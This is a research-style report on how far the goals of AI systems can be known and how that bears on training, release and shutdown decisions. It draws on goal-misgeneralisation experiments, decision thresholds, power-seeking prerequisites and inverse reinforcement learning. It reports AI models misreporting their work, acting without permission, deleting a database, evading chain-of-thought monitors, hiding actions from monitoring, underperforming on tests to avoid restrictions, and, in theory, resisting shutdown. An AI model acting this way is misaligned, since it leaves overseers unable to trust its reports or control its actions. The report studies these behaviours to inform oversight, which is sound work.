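# What must be known about how AI systems pursue goals in order to control them, and by when

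## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies that build advanced AI systems train them and then test them to find out what they have made. A system may do its tasks well in every trial and still use methods that its makers did not ask for and would not have allowed. Before the system is released to the public or given unrestricted access to a company's files and servers, somebody has to make a control decision, which is whether to permit, restrict, delay or stop it. The right decision depends largely on which goals the system pursues and how it pursues them, and researchers have no established way of finding that out.

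OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, faced such a decision in September 2026, when its model GPT-6.1 Astra was nearly ready for an October launch. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than any earlier OpenAI model at finishing hard tasks without human help, but it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It would also proceed without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI withheld the model. In Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says that it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work.

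Nearly two months later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. According to the card, the new version did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure how closely a model keeps to what people want, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more evaluation awareness, meaning recognition that it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.

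The person who signs off such a release would need to know why a model lapses as well as how often. Developers already count lapses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for two related models, includes tests of whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceptive interactions with users. But a count doesn't show what caused the lapses. If a model leaves obstacles out of its reports because training rewarded tidy reports, it will probably keep doing so at a steady rate, and users can learn to check. If it leaves them out because people who hear of obstacles tend to step in and stop the work, the omissions will cluster where stepping in matters most. Both models could get the same score on the same test, but the second would have a hidden aim, which is a goal or tendency that a model has and does not admit when asked. Researchers call a structured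 search for hidden aims an audit. Both possibilities have to be addressed in a safety case, which is a developer's argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### How a language model comes to have goals

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine what text it produces next. Its goals, so far as it has any, come from a process with several stages.

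In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the data as public internet material, material from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. This text describes many people who want things, so a model that predicts it well must be able to continue a plan, a lie or a surrender, but the prediction task does not single out any of these as the model's own.

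The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the textbook statement that the system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. This sum is written $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula describes what the algorithm pushes the weights towards, but the trained model may end up with any habit or aim that happened to earn the reward.

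The last stage is the instructions a model receives at run time. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a small grid and told it to walk to a goal square one move at a time. Here the goal is given in plain words, but how literally the model takes an instruction, what it will sacrifice to carry it out, and which of two conflicting instructions it follows all depend on weights that the earlier stages shaped.

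*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the underlying difficulty in general terms. Training picks a function $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, by its score on the training data. Two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can both score well on that data but behave differently on other inputs, so the score doesn't distinguish them. Which one training produces depends on which solutions the learning method favours and on chance, such as the random numbers it started from. The goal isn't written out explicitly in either set of weights.

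### Specified, pursued and instrumental goals

Suppose parents ask their daughter to walk the dog for an hour after school. She takes it to the park, where her friends are, and for months everybody is content. The specified goal, what the people in charge told her to achieve, is exercise for the dog. Then her friends start meeting in a café, and the dog spends its hour tied up outside. This shows that her pursued goal, the outcome that best explains and predicts what she does, is seeing her friends. She also looks for the lead every afternoon, but only because she can't set out without it, so finding the lead is an instrumental goal.

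Arghal and colleagues built a machine version. In one of their grids, a locked door blocks the way to the goal square, and the model has to pick up a key first. Reaching the square is the specified goal, and getting the key is an instrumental one. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the square in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now did nothing. The model still sometimes pursued the instrumental goal. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards it. The effect was weak, since about 97% of the model's moves were optimal, and "reach the square" remains much the best description of the goal it pursued.

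The same experiments bear on goal-directedness, the degree to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a given outcome. The model chose worse moves as the grids got larger and had more walls. Weaker goal-directedness and lack of skill could explain this decline equally well, and Arghal and colleagues describe the difficulty of telling them apart as a persistent weakness of judging goals by performance.

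### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

A pursued goal can part from the specified one in two ways, and the remedies differ.

Specification gaming means satisfying a goal as written while defeating its purpose. If the parents put a step counter on the dog's collar, the daughter can sit on a bench and swing the collar. Russell thinks this kind of problem is nearly unavoidable once capable machines leave the laboratory, because people can rarely write down everything they care about. He compares people in this position to someone granted three wishes, who always needs the third to undo the first two. In his account, people themselves put the dangerous objectives into the machine.

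Experiments with small game-playing agents complicate that account, or at least show a second way to reach the same outcome. In goal misgeneralisation, a system in new conditions pursues a goal that matched the specified one only in training. This can happen even if the specification is faultless. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations, the best known of which uses a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. During training the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers then placed it randomly, the agent still jumped and dodged as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

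The reward had been correct throughout, because the agents received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents learned to pursue it far more reliably.

A raw success rate can hide the failure. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin had moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from having learned to avoid monsters and lava, rather than from even a partial interest in coins.

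"Go right" was still a guess at the agent's goal, since it might have been heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going. But the critic, a second component of the agent that estimates during training how promising each situation is, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. A single training run with a correct reward had therefore left different wrong goals in two parts of the same system.

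In another of their games, an agent kept pursuing an instrumental goal beyond the point where it was useful. The agent earned reward only by opening chests, each chest used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. Given plenty of keys and few chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless to it.

None of this requires reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave a language model called Gopher ten worked dialogues in which it evaluated an expression with exactly two unknowns, asking the user for each value. They then gave it expressions with no unknowns. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?" and, once told, answered 8. It could plainly do the sum, but it had learned from the examples to question the user at least once before answering, even though its instructions said to give the value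 once all variables were known.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how a system scores on the reward it was trained on. A system that games its specification scores well on that reward, whereas one that has misgeneralised scores badly on it when conditions change. Developers can therefore look for gaming among their highest-scoring runs and fix it with a better specification. Misgeneralisation doesn't show up in training scores, because the intended and learned goals agree during training. Developers need new conditions to expose it and, usually, more varied training to fix it. It can also do more damage than incompetence. One of Shah and colleagues' agents had learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert. When they gave it a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the guide and accumulated penalties, whereas an agent that stood still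 would have received none.

The public facts about GPT-6.1 Astra fit either diagnosis. Jain told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it from giving up when it meets obstacles. Training may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks with too little regard for how it finished them, which would be gaming. Or persistence and obedience may have coincided in training but not on harder tasks.

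### What it means to say that a machine has a goal

People say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20 degrees, and this description predicts when the heating will come on. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used "goal" in this predictive sense. He said we take the "intentional stance" towards something when we treat it as having beliefs and goals, and that the test of the stance is whether it predicts behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used a stricter, structural sense, in which a system has a goal only if something inside it represents that goal.

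Shah and colleagues use the predictive sense and say outright that their definition needs neither an internal representation nor a desire. Langosco and colleagues turn it into arithmetic. Take a path $\tau$ that a system has followed and ask how probable it is on each of two hypotheses:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

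The first sum is for the case where the system was pursuing a goal, and runs over possible goals $R$, each weighted by its prior probability $\eta(R)$. The second runs over mechanical rules $d$ that pursue no goal. If the first sum is larger, a goal explains the system's behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. In a small grid, a policy that reliably walked to the target's former location had a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved erratically elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments, such as the one a language model works in on a company's servers.

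Prediction is also harder with language models than with animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares them with dogs. People know roughly what a dog wants, so they can infer from its actions what it believes about, for example, unguarded food. A language model's wants and beliefs are both uncertain, and many combinations of the two could explain the same behavior.

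That is one reason to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict what it does. One of its common tools is the probe, a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from another model's internal activity. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) require a structural goal to be a state that exists before the action, can be carried out by different means, and lasts until the work is done. They found such states in a coding model for small steps like "check whether the word is a palindrome". They could usually identify the coming step a few tokens (word-sized pieces of text) before the model began to write it, and when they copied the state into a program in another language, the model tended to carry out the same step there. The model seemed to maintain its goal by repeatedly going back to the prompt and comparing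 it with the work so far. So language models can have goals in the structural sense. These steps were written in the prompt, though, which makes them much easier to look for than an aim that the model acquired in training and nobody wrote down.

From here on, this report uses "goal" in the predictive sense unless it explicitly refers to internal structure. Control decisions depend on what a system will do, and a prediction can inform them even if philosophers disagree about whether a thermostat has goals. But how reliably a predictive goal describes a system depends on the range of situations in which the system was observed. For example, "it wants the coin" predicted the CoinRun agent's behavior throughout training, when the coin was always at the end of the level, but often failed when the coin was placed elsewhere.

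### Human-level capability

People who argue about when this knowledge must be ready often set the deadline as "before AI reaches human level", a phrase with several meanings. Here it means performing as well as skilled people across most intellectual work, unless another definition is given. Russell defines general-purpose AI more strictly, as a system that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where humans do well. Because his definition covers any such environment rather than most, and includes physical work, his milestone can hardly come first and may come years later. A third approach uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The date then depends on the rate chosen, since a model will complete month-long projects 50% of the time before it completes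 them 95% of the time.

Russell also doubts that there will be any single moment at which AI overtakes people, because its abilities are so uneven. He expects that by the time a system matched humans in every area, it would be far beyond them in many. This affects the deadline, because a system might outdo every human expert at breaking into computers, or at noticing that it is being tested, while still doing ordinary office work badly. A company that waited for the office work to improve would by then have given the system access.

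## Which decisions depend on which facts

An AI company makes several control decisions about the same model, often months apart, and each requires different knowledge. The company first decides whether to start a training run and then, as results come in, whether to continue it. During the run, the model can act only inside its training environments, provided they contain it. Next, the company decides whether its own staff may use the model, which brings the model close to the company's code and to the work on its successors. The company then decides whether to give the model tools and network access, so that it can, for example, run programs, send e-mail or browse the internet. Companies treat these as separate questions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned run in August 2026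 while smaller ones went ahead, and it let tool-using work resume only case by case.

Once a company releases a model, strangers will use it in ways that nobody at the company tried. If the company publishes the weights, it can't take them back. Governments decide whether to require outside audits and which AI systems to buy. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that American agencies prefer systems whose inner workings people can understand. A decision to halt can come at any stage, and somebody then has to carry it out against a system that is already running.

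Company rules for releasing a model depend mostly on its capability. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) describes this as standard practice at the leading laboratories and quotes OpenAI's framework, under which OpenAI does not deploy a highly capable model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Capability largely determines how much harm a model could do, but the likelihood of that harm also depends on the model's goals and methods. A release decision has to consider both the severity of the harm and its likelihood.

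### A threshold for proceeding

Let $B$ be the benefit of proceeding if the system is safe, $L$ the loss if it is not, and $p$ the probability that it is not. On average, proceeding is worth

$$(1-p)B - pL,$$

and not proceeding is worth nothing. Proceeding is therefore the better choice only if $(1-p)B > pL$, which rearranges to

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

As an illustration, if a failure does 14 times as much harm as a success does good ($B = 1$, $L = 14$), the threshold is 1/15, or 6.7%. A one-in-ten chance of failure is then too high.

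Doctors have had a rule of this kind since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating, and above which the doctor treats. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this threshold as $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and $H$ is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing "the patient has the disease" with "the system is safe", and $H$ with $L$, gives the company's rule. With the numbers used here, the company proceeds when the probability that the system is safe is above 93.3%.

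The threshold depends on the stakes. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* (Boyles, Lynen and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of when clinicians would treat HIV-positive adults for this disease, which kills nearly everyone who goes untreated. The clinicians wanted a probability of at least 51.4% before treating a very stable patient, but 0% was enough for a very unstable one. In AI, mostly $L$ changes from one decision to the next. If a training run is so well sealed that a failure would do only as much harm as a success would do good, the threshold is 50%. If the company is about to publish the weights and puts the loss at 999 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.1%. It can therefore be acceptable to train a model but not to release it, even though $p$ is the same for both decisions.

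The rule as stated also assumes that waiting causes no loss. *The threshold model revisited* sets out a fuller medical version, in which each of the four combinations (treat or not, disease or not) has its own value. If waiting causes a loss of $C$ whether or not the system is safe, the condition becomes $p < (B+C)/(B+L)$, and a $C$ of 0.5 raises the threshold from 6.7% to 10%. The Federation's memo is about this loss, and warns that policymakers may have to choose between deploying powerful systems they don't understand and falling behind by slowing down. People who agree on $p$ may therefore still disagree about a release because they differ over $C$.

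For a given decision, a fact about a system is worth learning only if it can move $p$ across the threshold. Suppose a company puts $p$ at 40%, and the best news it could get would lower this to 15%. If 15% is still above the threshold, the company will hold the model back either way. Boyles and colleagues work through a medical equivalent, in which a doctor treats at any probability of disease above 2% and has a test whose negative result is a tenth as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. A negative result therefore divides the odds of disease by ten. To end at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, a patient must start at odds of 10 to 49, or about 17%. (Boyles and colleagues read 20% off a chart.) If the probability starts higher than that, it stays above 2% even after a negative result, so the test cannot change the decision to treat. The same arithmetic can show how accurate an audit must be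 before a clean result justifies a release.

Several facts may together move $p$ across a threshold even if none of them could do so alone, so rejecting them one by one would be a mistake. A finding that can't change the choice between the current options may also be useful because it points to a better one. Boyles and colleagues note that a test that can't affect whether to treat may still reveal resistance to a drug, and so affect which drug to use. Similarly, a company that learns how a model oversteps its limits may find a restriction that reduces $L$.

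### Six kinds of fact

| Kind of fact | What somebody has to find out | Decisions it could change | Example of a finding that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursued goal | Which outcome best predicts what the system does? | Continue training; release | The model aims at passing the tests, whether or not the code works: retrain it |
| Reach of the goal | How far ahead, and over how much of the world, does the goal extend? | Internal use; tools and network access | The goal ends with the task: long unsupervised runs become more acceptable |
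| Means and limits | Which methods will the system use, and does it stay within its authorisation? | Tools and network access; release | The model looks for a way round a missing permission: keep it off the network |
| Response to correction | Does the system accept new instructions, retraining and shutdown? | Tools and network access; halt | The model delays a shutdown in tests: halt it while halting still works |
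| Stability | Does the goal stay the same in other contexts, in other copies and after further training? | Release; outside audit | An update changes the model's behaviour: require a new audit |
| Predictability | Would these findings hold for a stronger successor? | Start the next training run | Predictions for the last model failed: take a smaller step |

Developers most need to know which goal a model pursues while they can still change it. If they discover during training that the goal is wrong, they can alter the reward or the training data. If they discover it only after release, they have to choose between restricting the model and withdrawing it.

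Knowing an AI's goal precisely is useful whether or not the goal is good. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* distinguishes how misaligned a designer expects an AI to be, on average, from how uncertain the designer is about its bias. Users can correct an AI's estimates if they are always 10% too high, but not if they might be anywhere from 30% too low to 50% too high, even though the average error is the same.

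People tend to overlook how widely a goal applies because the same goal can be harmless in one setting and cause serious problems in another. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from safety engineering to imagined failures of oversight. In one of them, an AI agent is assigned to flag conversations that reveal a threat. Its developers also trained it to value privacy highly, so it doesn't flag conversations when doing so would identify the speakers, and it misses key threats. The people in charge knew about the privacy training but hadn't worked out that the goal would affect this task.

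Stability matters for release because a company runs many copies of one model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in a February 2025 essay that copies of the same weights are highly correlated in their alignment, so if one copy would turn against its users in a given situation, the others probably would too. A firm with a thousand employees, by contrast, can expect most of them to be honest even if a few are not. Carlsmith adds that some of this correlation may persist between successive generations of a model, and even between models that different companies trained by similar methods. The correlation raises $L$ and weakens any plan in which one copy checks another.

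The decision to start a training run, unlike the others, is made before the system exists. All the evidence about the system comes from its predecessors, so the decision depends on whether they can be used to predict how the new system will pursue goals.

### Why knowing the goal does not settle the means

Russell bases his larger argument on how the field has defined intelligence. Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means and not about ends. AI research adopted the same division in what Russell calls the standard model, in which people set a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. People want to hand over the work of finding the means, so someone who knew a system's objective completely would still not know what it was going to do. They would be even less able to predict its actions as it became able to find methods that no person had thought of.

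Russell worries that some means are useful for almost any objective. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever other people want or do. A capable machine with a fixed objective would have reason to gain power in this sense, and he warns that such machines may take pre-emptive steps to ensure they achieve their objective. One such step would be to prevent people from switching the machine off, since it could not achieve its objective while off.

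Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and lets the user veto it, the user will permit only the good case, and the expected value is 6. So the machine does better by letting the user control the off-switch. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, waiting would gain it nothing, and would make things worse if the user sometimes vetoed good actions by mistake. In Russell's framework, an uncertain machine never has a reason to resist being switched off, provided the user's choices reflect what the user wants, which he concedes they often don't.

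Goal misgeneralisation weakens Russell's explanation of where bad goals come from, but not his argument about means, which applies to any fixed goal that a capable system pursues. Still, nobody can assume that a given model will resist correction or that it will defer. Most models are not built on his plan, and people have to observe them to learn how they respond to correction.

Knowing that an AI agent's goal is acceptable is not enough to decide how to control it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, made a purchase without asking for the required confirmation. An agent trying to finish the user's task could have done both without any sinister goal, so a company that had established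 only that its agent was pursuing the task would have learned little about either danger.

### Facts that matter only together

Russell shows that a machine has some reason to seek power. Carlsmith identifies three sets of prerequisites that must hold before it would actually do so.

The first set of conditions concerns agency. The system must be able to make plans and compare them, its behaviour must come from that planning, it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and it must consider plans that involve gaining power in ways nobody intended, which Carlsmith calls "rogue options". The second set concerns motivation. The system must care, at least a little, about outcomes in the world, and far enough ahead for power to be useful. In Carlsmith's example, an AI has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Breaking into other computers for extra processing capacity might help in principle,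 but the AI may not have time to do it.

The third set concerns incentives, and here Carlsmith thinks that people often reason too loosely. He compares the AI with an employee who wonders whether to hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about \$10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under another name. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money on those terms (ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (inhibition), how much she fears getting caught (failure aversion), and how content she is with her job (satisfaction). Carlsmith gives no formula, but one can write the condition for stealing roughly as

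$$s(A-I)-(1-s)F > N,$$

where $s$ is the chance of success and $A$, $I$, $F$ and $N$ stand for the four attitudes in that order. Take $A=10$, $I=3$, $F=5$ and $N=2$, which are invented values. At $s=0.5$ the left side is 1, and she stays honest. At $s=0.8$ it is 4.6, and she steals. Nothing about her motives has changed. The company had merely neglected its payment system.

An audit that found this employee trustworthy would therefore have been right about her behaviour only under the old security. The same goes for an audit of a model that later gains network access. Carlsmith calls shaping a system's motives "motivation control" and shaping its opportunities "option control", and says that societies prevent crime by combining the two, making theft difficult and teaching children that it is wrong. A company can't infer much from a fact about a system's motives until it knows which options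 the system will have.

Deliberate power-seeking requires all three prerequisites, so its probability can't exceed that of the least likely one. With a threshold of 6.7%, a company could rule out this danger by showing that any one prerequisite had less than a 6.7% chance of being met, without examining the other two. Otherwise, it would need to know how likely the prerequisites are to be met together. Suppose the chances are 60%, 50% and 20%. If they are independent, the joint probability is 6%, just under the threshold. But the same advances in planning could bring all three about, and if the least likely prerequisite is met only when the other two are, the joint probability is 20%. Accurate separate studies of the three prerequisites therefore wouldn't be enough to settle the decision. This analysis also doesn't cover accidents, such as a careless agent deleting a database, which can happen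 without any of the incentive conditions being met.

Carlsmith believes that existing AI agents already meet many of the agency and motivation prerequisites, and that companies will keep building systems that do, because a good artificial employee has to plan and care about results. He finds the case for the incentive prerequisites much less clear. The classic argument for them assumes an AI so powerful that it could take over the world easily and by many routes. Because success is nearly certain, $s$ is close to 1 and aversion to failure hardly matters. Because there are many routes, the AI can probably find one to which it has little objection, so $I$ is small. The condition then reduces to $A > N$, meaning the AI need only value having power somewhat more than its best alternative. Below that level of capability, locks, monitors and the AI's aversion to failure all help prevent takeover.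 As systems approach that level, safety depends increasingly on their motivations.

### Reliability and limits on access

Many engineers would say that controlling an AI system should start with safeguards around it, not with knowledge of its goals. Banks don't know what their clerks really want, and they manage with cash limits, cameras and a second signature. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, without mentioning the machine's goals. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) claims that reliability is mainly a property of a system's architecture, the arrangement of parts that turns a model's free-form output into predictable actions that people can check.

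In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for limiting AI systems' power instead of trying to make powerful systems want the right things. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but argue that this leads to loss of control only if AI systems acquire a great deal of power. Their methods come largely from other branches of engineering. Under "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a preset safety limit, and designers make its actions reversible wherever they can. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds isolated environments, networks that refuse every connection not on an approved list, and kill switches. According to the paper, training a model's values may reduce failures, but dependable operation also needs external controls.

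Economic theory gives this position some support. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how a designer can bound the damage from an AI of unknown alignment by limiting its information and discretion, without testing it for misalignment. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) compare delegating one kind of decision to an agent with delegating every kind. People often delegate particular decisions to imperfectly aligned agents, such as financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the agent's skill more than makes up for the misalignment. But Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, delegating every kind of decision is rational only if the person would come to share the agent's preferences among all possible actions after learning exactly what it believes and wants.

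One of their examples shows how a modest difference in preferences can make even a narrow delegation go wrong. Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own, she does best by always opening it, which earns her 2 on average. Bob knows one of the values that the box doesn't hold, but his payoff from opening it is hers plus 4 or minus 3, and she doesn't know which. Across the twelve equally likely cases, Alice would earn an average of 1.92 by letting Bob decide, compared with 2.33 if he shared her preferences exactly. A fact about Bob's goals therefore changes whether Alice should delegate, though the difference is only a fraction of a point. If the box could have held −5,000, she would have wanted a limit on what he could open as well as a better idea of his preferences.

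The objection therefore succeeds where outside limits cap the loss, as in a training run in a sealed environment or internal use with narrow tools and reversible actions. In these cases $L$ is small and the threshold is high, so a company can proceed while knowing little about the model's goals. For example, a model that sorts invoices and can't send payments needs to be accurate, but there is little need to know its goals.

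It is less certain whether present agents are reliable enough even for that. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their measures also show why reliability is no substitute for knowledge of goals. They score consistency of outcome as $(2\hat p-1)^2$, averaged over tasks, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. This scoring makes sense, because predictable failures are easier to plan for. But an agent that pursued the wrong goal with perfect regularity would also appear very consistent. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude value alignment and adversarial attacks, so their definition of reliability covers accidents and ordinary variation, but not a system that works against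 its overseers.

When a system has broad tool and network access, the objection succeeds only in part, because the system may be good at finding holes in the limits placed on it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers of OpenAI's internal safeguards found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Once a company knows that its model could get past the safeguards, it is relying on the model having no goal that would lead it to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic in large part because they think AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI's help. Anyone who doubts this has reason to doubt that the limits will hold.

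Some limits also depend on facts about goals from the start. If a company grants access according to a model's score on capability tests, it assumes that the model tried. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* notes that when a lower score brings more access, a capable system has an incentive to underperform, and that frontier models have done so when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. If the monitor is itself an AI, the company must know the monitor's goals. In another imagined case from *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, a monitoring agent has acquired a separate goal of learning as much as it can. It obeys instructions only when they don't interfere with that goal, and its supervisors miss a threat because they don't know about the goal.

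The objection fails most plainly when a developer publishes a model's weights, because whoever runs the model then controls its limits and can leave them out. By contrast, if an agent breaks into a system it had no permission to enter, its operators can stop it on that evidence alone, without a theory of what goal it was pursuing. They will need such a theory when they decide whether to restart it.

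## Inferring a system's goal from its behaviour

To infer a goal from behaviour, a tester lists candidate goals, finds a situation in which they predict different actions, and compares what the system does there with the predictions. Langosco and colleagues did this when they moved the coin in CoinRun. Finding such a situation is usually the hard part, because every goal on the list fits everything the system did in training.

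The developers of a coding model trained on tasks with automatic tests may want to know whether its goal is to write working programs or only to pass the tests. The training tests were good, so programs that passed them also worked, and both goals predicted the same code. To distinguish the goals, a tester could ask for a program that recognises leap years and include one deliberately wrong test, which expects 1900 to be a leap year (it wasn't). If the model's goal is to write working programs, it should write the correct rule, fail that test and explain why, whereas if its goal is to pass the tests, it should add an exception for 1900.

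Suppose a model whose goal is to write working programs would still add the exception 10% of the time by mistake, and a model whose goal is to pass the tests would add it 80% of the time. If the tester starts with even odds and then sees the exception, the odds become 8 to 1 that the goal is to pass the tests, a probability of 89%. Seeing the same result in three unrelated tasks would make the odds 512 to 1.

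But those odds compare only the two goals on the list. A model that aimed to do whatever the user's files specified would add the exception too, and so would a model that wanted working programs and believed that 1900 was a leap year. The tester can distinguish these explanations, for example by telling the model that correctness matters more than passing the tests, or by asking it about 1900 in an unrelated conversation. But testers can only design trials to rule out explanations that someone has thought of. They also have to assume that the model behaves in trials as it would at work, which can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested.

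### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning replaces the handwritten list with a search through all possible reward functions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed in 2000, starts from a policy and looks for the rewards that would make it the best policy available. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the basic theorem. If $R$ lists the reward for each state of the environment, the observed policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

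$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

$P_\pi$ is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy, and $P_a$ is the same table for an agent that always takes action $a$. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state. So the inequality means that no other action would lead, on average, to states with a higher expected reward than the action the agent chooses.

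Many reward functions pass this test. One is always $R=0$, under which every behaviour is optimal, including the one observed. Reward functions can also differ only in their scale and zero point. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same choices in every environment as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and Amin and Singh reasonably treat these as one goal written in two ways.

The ambiguity that matters is between goals that would lead to different behaviour in some situations but have led to the same behaviour so far. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a small maze takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x includes it. Watching the agent in this maze can't show which is true, however long we watch, but rearranging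 the walls can. In one new maze, the agent's behaviour shows that y has some value to it, and in another, it chooses y, four steps away, over x, eleven steps away. If we assume a discount factor of 0.8 and that the agent collects the reward for as long as it stays, this choice also implies that y is worth at least $0.8^{7}$ times as much as x, or about 21%.

People who build systems that imitate an expert can often tolerate the ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that earlier work mostly aimed to mimic good behaviour in the environments studied, not to generalise to new tasks. If a robot only has to copy a driver on roads the driver has used, any reward that fits the driver's behaviour is good enough. Decisions about how to control a system require more than a good fit, because rewards that fit equally well in training may lead to very different behaviour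 after release.

All this assumes that the agent chooses optimally. Real systems make mistakes, and once the observer allows for mistakes a further ambiguity appears. A common model of an imperfect agent gives each action $a$ in situation $s$ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta U(a,s)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta U(a',s)}},$$

where $U$ is how much the agent values the action's expected result and $\beta$ is how reliably it acts on its values. At $\beta=0$ it chooses at random. Only the product $\beta U$ appears in the formula, so an agent that wants something a great deal and pursues it sloppily looks exactly like one that wants it half as much and is twice as careful. Changing the sign of both $\beta$ and $U$ makes no difference either. A chess program that loses every game as fast as possible might be an expert at trying to lose, or it might want to win and judge every move backwards.

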